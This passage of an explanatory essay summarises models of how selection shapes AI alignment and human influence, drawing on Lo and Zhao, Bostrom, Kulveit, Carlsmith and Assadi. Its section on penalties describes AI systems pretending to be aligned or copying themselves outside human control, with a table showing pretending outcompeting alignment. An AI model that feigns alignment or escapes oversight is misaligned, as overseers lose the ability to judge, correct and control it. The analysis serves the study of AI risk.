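*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if the result is negative and one if it is above one. The formula starts with the value of the insurance, *p*/*c*. It then subtracts the restoration that reaches self-directed instances by mistake and the family's own ability to recover. In the example, the insurance is worth 0.2, mistakes take away 0.054 and there is no self-repair, so the best share is about 14.6%.

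Lo and Zhao derive two thresholds from this. With the same failure rate and cost, and no self-repair, people must restore the right instances more than 85.5% of the time, or selection favours no alignment. If a family's own repair capacity reaches about 20% of what people provide, selection favours no alignment however accurate people are. These limits interact, so at 95% accuracy, self-repair at 13.4% of human capacity is enough to remove alignment, and self-repair at 10% cuts the best share from 14.6% to 3.7%.

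Selection can also push a population past these thresholds. A family might spend part of its earnings on self-repair instead of on helping people. In the example, helping people adds nine units of expected restoration for each unit of earnings given up. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than nine units, the model predicts an abrupt switch from some alignment to none.

Growth in the AI population alone can have the same effect. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's share of that help falls as the population grows. If self-repair starts at 10% of human capacity, population growth of about a third raises the ratio to 13.4%, and alignment disappears with no change in the technology or the people.

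People also have to keep checking which systems helped, which takes effort. Everyone may share the benefits, so a council that doesn't check saves money and gets the same benefits from its neighbours' work. If careful people are right 95% of the time and the others restore systems at random, about 79% of people must be careful before selection favours any alignment. In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit carefulness, so it disappears over generations if its benefits are entirely shared. Real councils could abandon checking much faster by copying neighbours with lower bills. They could also agree to fund a joint inspectorate, which the model doesn't include.

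The insurance argument relies heavily on instances acting independently. Lo and Zhao also consider a family whose instances all do the same thing in each cycle, so it can't keep a mixture. With the example's numbers and 95% accuracy, such a family grows about 4.4% more slowly per cycle if it is always aligned than if it never is, so selection favours no alignment even though both thresholds are met. This seems a serious weakness, because copies of one model often respond to similar situations in similar ways.

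### When alignment survives but people do not

Even if selection preserves some alignment, people may need more of it than selection preserves. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population in each human generation as

γ + Λ[*f*β₊ − (1 − *f*)β₋],

where γ is the growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. The weight Λ rises as AI becomes more abundant compared with people.

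Suppose an aligned instance does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm (β₊ = 2, β₋ = 1). The bracket is then 3*f* − 1, so AI activity harms people overall unless at least a third of instances are aligned. With 15% aligned, the bracket is −0.55. If γ is 0.1 and Λ is 0.05, the human population still grows, at a rate of about 0.07. If Λ rises to 0.5, the growth rate falls to about −0.18. The population would still shrink at that Λ even with perfect accuracy, which would raise the aligned share only to 20%.

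The outcome then depends on whether AI can recover without people. If it can't, a shrinking human population means fewer restorations, so later failures reduce the AI population and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, the human population then never dwindles to nothing. If AI can sustain fast enough growth by itself, the human decline can reinforce itself, because fewer people can restore less, which further weakens the reason for alignment.

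Whether the human population recovers or collapses can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only when failures happened. In 52% of them, alignment rose above the required level within ten human generations, and the human population then kept growing. Frequent early failures helped people by holding back AI growth until the human population, and with it the reward for alignment, had increased.

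These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody knows the chance of a failure that would wipe out every unrestored copy of a model, or how AI activity will affect the size of the human population. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, selection produced enough alignment in 2.4% of them, even with no self-repair. They warn against reading this figure as a probability. "Alignment" here refers only to behaviour, so their model does not cover what the systems want.

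Rewards in normal times look more promising in the model. Without waiting for a failure, people could give extra computing power or money to systems they judge to be aligned. If they judge correctly 95% of the time, a reward worth about 11% of an instance's earnings covers the 10% cost of alignment, and selection then favours full alignment even if failures are rare. In the 400,000 random combinations, a reward of 20% raised the proportion with enough alignment from 2.4% to 36.4%.

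### How penalties can reward pretending

A council could also refuse to copy systems that neglect people. In Lo and Zhao's model of control, evaluators reduce the copying of any system they judge to be self-directed. A system can accept the penalty, become aligned, pretend to be aligned, or find a way to copy itself outside human control. Suppose these last three options lower growth by 10%, 15% and 20%, and evaluators misjudge one self-directed or aligned system in ten. The growth of each type, compared with an unpenalised self-directed system, is then:

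| Reduction in copying | Self-directed | Aligned | Pretending | Escaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Alignment does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-direction is the most successful. Above it, pretending has the advantage, because the penalty hurts aligned systems that evaluators misjudge, while pretenders always pass. Better evaluation widens the range. If evaluators make mistakes half as often, alignment does better than pretending and escaping even under the maximum penalty.

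Good behaviour can also outlast the conditions that produced it. In simulations, Lo and Zhao established alignment with penalties and rewards, then removed those incentives. In all three cases, at least 87% of AI activity was still aligned on average over the next human generation, or 50 AI cycles, but selection was moving the populations towards 48%, 38% and 20% aligned activity. A council that inspected its systems during that generation would see excellent results, even though alignment might eventually fall below the level people need.

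### Losing influence without losing a fight

People could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to attend to what people want. The losses also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power have less influence over the laws that might protect them.

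Suppose residents' wages provide 80% of a town's tax revenue and data centres provide 20%. A council that ignores the residents soon runs out of money. If automation reduces the residents' share to 5%, the council can survive losing them but can't survive losing the data centres. When residents and data centres compete for electricity, the council then has a strong reason to favour the data centres, even if every AI system in town does exactly what its owner asks.

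Carlsmith argues that AI systems could compete on behalf of people who can't compete as workers, which is a good answer to the claim that losing jobs must mean losing influence. The argument is weaker for residents who own little, and it assumes that governments will keep protecting property and votes when they no longer depend on most of the people who hold them. Carlsmith himself thinks the worry that remains after solving alignment is clearest when put as the possibility that good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage.

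Lo and Zhao describe a related loss mathematically. In their model, people either keep the skills to manage without AI, which reduces how many descendants they have, or rely on it. Only those with the skills have descendants in a generation when AI fails. The share of people with the skills that selection favours is the chance that AI fails in a generation, divided by the proportion by which keeping the skills reduces descendants. If that chance is 6% and the reduction is 30%, the share is 20%.

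The penalty people can impose on self-directed AI systems depends on how much of the population is independent. If a fully independent population could reduce the copying of these systems by 50%, a population that is 20% independent could reduce it by 10%. If alignment reduces a system's copying by 20%, a 10% penalty is too small to favour aligned systems, even if evaluators never make mistakes. The chance of failure would have to exceed 12% before selection preserved enough independence, so people have less reason to keep the skills they need to control AI as it becomes more reliable.

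A town could maintain those skills by paying some of its staff to run the buses by hand for one week a year, as hospitals test backup generators, instead of relying on selection among its residents. But the expense would be easy to cut after 20 years without a failure.

### Why preventing bad variants is not enough

The council might prefer to ensure that nobody ever builds a system that cares only about expansion, but in his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom calls this strategy a "non-starter" as a complete solution. Even with perfect copying, agents could come to care only about growth as they learn and gain new abilities. Preventing this might require banning experiments, self-improvement and new forms of organisation, which he considers undesirable in itself.

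Prevention may also come too late, because some people alive today would probably upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure if it helped them spread. Bostrom sees no way to remove such people that is both practical and ethical. A few exceptions would undermine the strategy. If one agent in a million grows at 10% a year while the rest grow at 9%, its descendants equal the others in about 1,400 years.

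He does support prevention that requires few resources, is ethically acceptable and targets a specific danger, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values. He also suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent that wants to modify its mind first appoints someone it trusts to reverse the change if it would have rejected the result beforehand. An uploaded person could appoint a copy of herself.

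### Taxing expansion and paying for wellbeing

Bostrom's main proposal is to change which traits succeed. Laws and institutions already affect who prospers, and he argues that a society could deliberately arrange them to favour caring, or eudaemonic, agents. It would need to restrain only those agents that shrink the space available to caring ones. Robots without feelings could be allowed to own property, for example, even if they reduced the caring agents' share of the world's wealth, as long as they increased the total amount those agents have.

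A ban on outsourcing mental abilities would protect minds like ours, but it would also prevent much productive work. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that keep their own consciousness and interests. People would then still outsource the tasks where the benefit is greatest.

The transfer needed to stop the caring population's share from shrinking depends on how large that share is. In the growth example, the expanding population grows at 10% a year and the caring one at 9%. If they are the same size, a 5% tax on the expanders' growth, paid to the caring population, brings both to 9.5%. If the caring population is only a tenth of the total, a 1% tax is enough, and both grow at 9.9%. The tax holds the caring population's share where it is but does not increase it. If the council introduced the tax later, after that share had shrunk, it could set a lower rate but would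 preserve a smaller share.

Without a tax, happy lives would depend on voluntary spending by people who value them. Apart from the risk that powerful rivals will steal from caring agents, Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The first is that values can drift, and the caring population shrinks unless as many agents come to care as stop caring. The second is a free-rider problem. A million people may all want joy and friendship to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference, so they spend their money on other things and all regret the outcome.

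### Why a local policy can fail

A tax can stop selection only where someone can collect it. Suppose the two taxed populations, both growing at 9.5%, share the world with a power that is as large as both together, contains only expanders and grows at 10%. Selection continues between the two powers, and after 500 years the taxed populations make up about 7.6% of the total.

Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can put wellbeing ahead of output, but it still has to prevent internal rivals from overthrowing its basic rules. In his account, it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a permanent alliance, or even a shared moral code with ways of enforcing itself. It might interfere very little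 in daily life and tolerate a wide range of experiments, as long as it could step in when one became dangerous.

A government can't quickly send orders to another galaxy, so Bostrom suggests giving every settler a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws, including a law that all descendants must have the same desire. As technology improved, the settlers would have to check each new generation more strictly. The singleton could also delay settlement until these methods were reliable. The political order would then depend on solving the alignment problem, since one badly made probe could start the competition that the singleton exists to prevent.

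### Whether coordination could replace a world government

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers more ways to avoid an *evolutionary future*, his term for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and competition that someone set up on purpose, such as elections, doesn't count.

His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or become farmers. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so most people would probably not have chosen the change, but no Stone Age authority could have stopped it.

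Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that communities can safely ignore their competitors. A strong alliance might count as a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition, so Assadi and Bostrom disagree less about coordination than first appears. Defensive advantage is a real alternative to a singleton. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands could live as they wished without defeating or bargaining with farmers. In space, however, a caring civilisation might have to compete hard to become safe before it could turn to living well.

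Coordination without a central authority has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They enforced the rules themselves. Globally, countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

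An agreement about AI and space would be harder to enforce. Suppose two powers agree that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the stronger power 60% of the disputed resources, but those resources might make it strong enough to return for more. Assadi discusses machines that both sides build together to enforce a treaty, and describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how such machines could be rigged. Entrants had to write inspection software that looked honest to experts reading the code but accepted fake nuclear weapons as real, so that a country could get credit for disarming while keeping its weapons. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material.

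Some people expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi thinks this may not work, because a system built like today's neural networks might not understand its own code much better than people understand their brains.

Assadi estimates the risk of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chances that each of the three conditions will be absent, given that the earlier ones are. Chances of 70%, 60% and 50% give a risk of 21%. To put the risk below 1%, someone has to be confident about several very uncertain things, for example that each condition has at least an 80% chance of being met if the earlier ones fail. The product is a lower bound only for someone who believes that competition will certainly decide the future when all three conditions are absent. It also assumes that humanity hasn't already died out or lost control to AI. But even a world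 government might choose badly, or collapse after a million years and leave nearly all of the future to competition.

### What enforced limits could cost

An authority that can stop dangerous competition can also stop many other activities. Carlsmith lists limits on reproduction, space settlement, technical progress and military growth as possible ways to restrain locust-like agents. He finds these measures frightening but potentially necessary. Whoever enforces them has to predict which agents will become dangerous and stop them while they are still weak, so a government might come to treat every promising newcomer as a threat.

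He also warns against comparing real competition with the ideal control people tend to imagine, in which a wise authority prevents only the worst outcomes. Real control may bring totalitarian rule, incompetence or a single culture that never changes. Even a well-meaning authority might behave like a guild and keep newcomers out to protect its members.

Competition between countries helps expose bad governments, and a world government would remove that check. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that people under a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to compare it with. Such a state could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might make it more stable, because rulers can ban all change more easily than they can identify and ban only the changes that threaten them. Assadi therefore thinks that encouraging coordination among several powers may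 be more promising than promoting a world government. Bostrom also acknowledges that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent. His argument that only a singleton could control evolution does not settle whether anyone should try to create one now.

Whether to create a world government depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that unrestrained competition will shape the future, and that this would destroy 60% of its value. The expected loss is 18%. A world government might reduce the chance to 5% and the expected loss to 3%, but it might also become a permanent tyranny that destroys 95% of the value. If the chance of tyranny is 10%, the total expected loss with a world government is 12.5%, which is less than the 18% without one. If the chance is 20%, the total rises to 22%. On these numbers, a world government is worth having only if the chance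 of tyranny is below about 16%.

Assadi also questions whether trying would achieve much. The more strongly someone believes that competition, rather than leaders, shapes history, the less they should expect from leaders who try to change its course. However, some useful measures do not require control of the whole world. The council can check which systems helped its residents, pay for good results and keep some staff who can run the town without AI. If these measures slow the town down, its neighbours may outgrow it, but the measures would not give anyone the power to rule everyone else.
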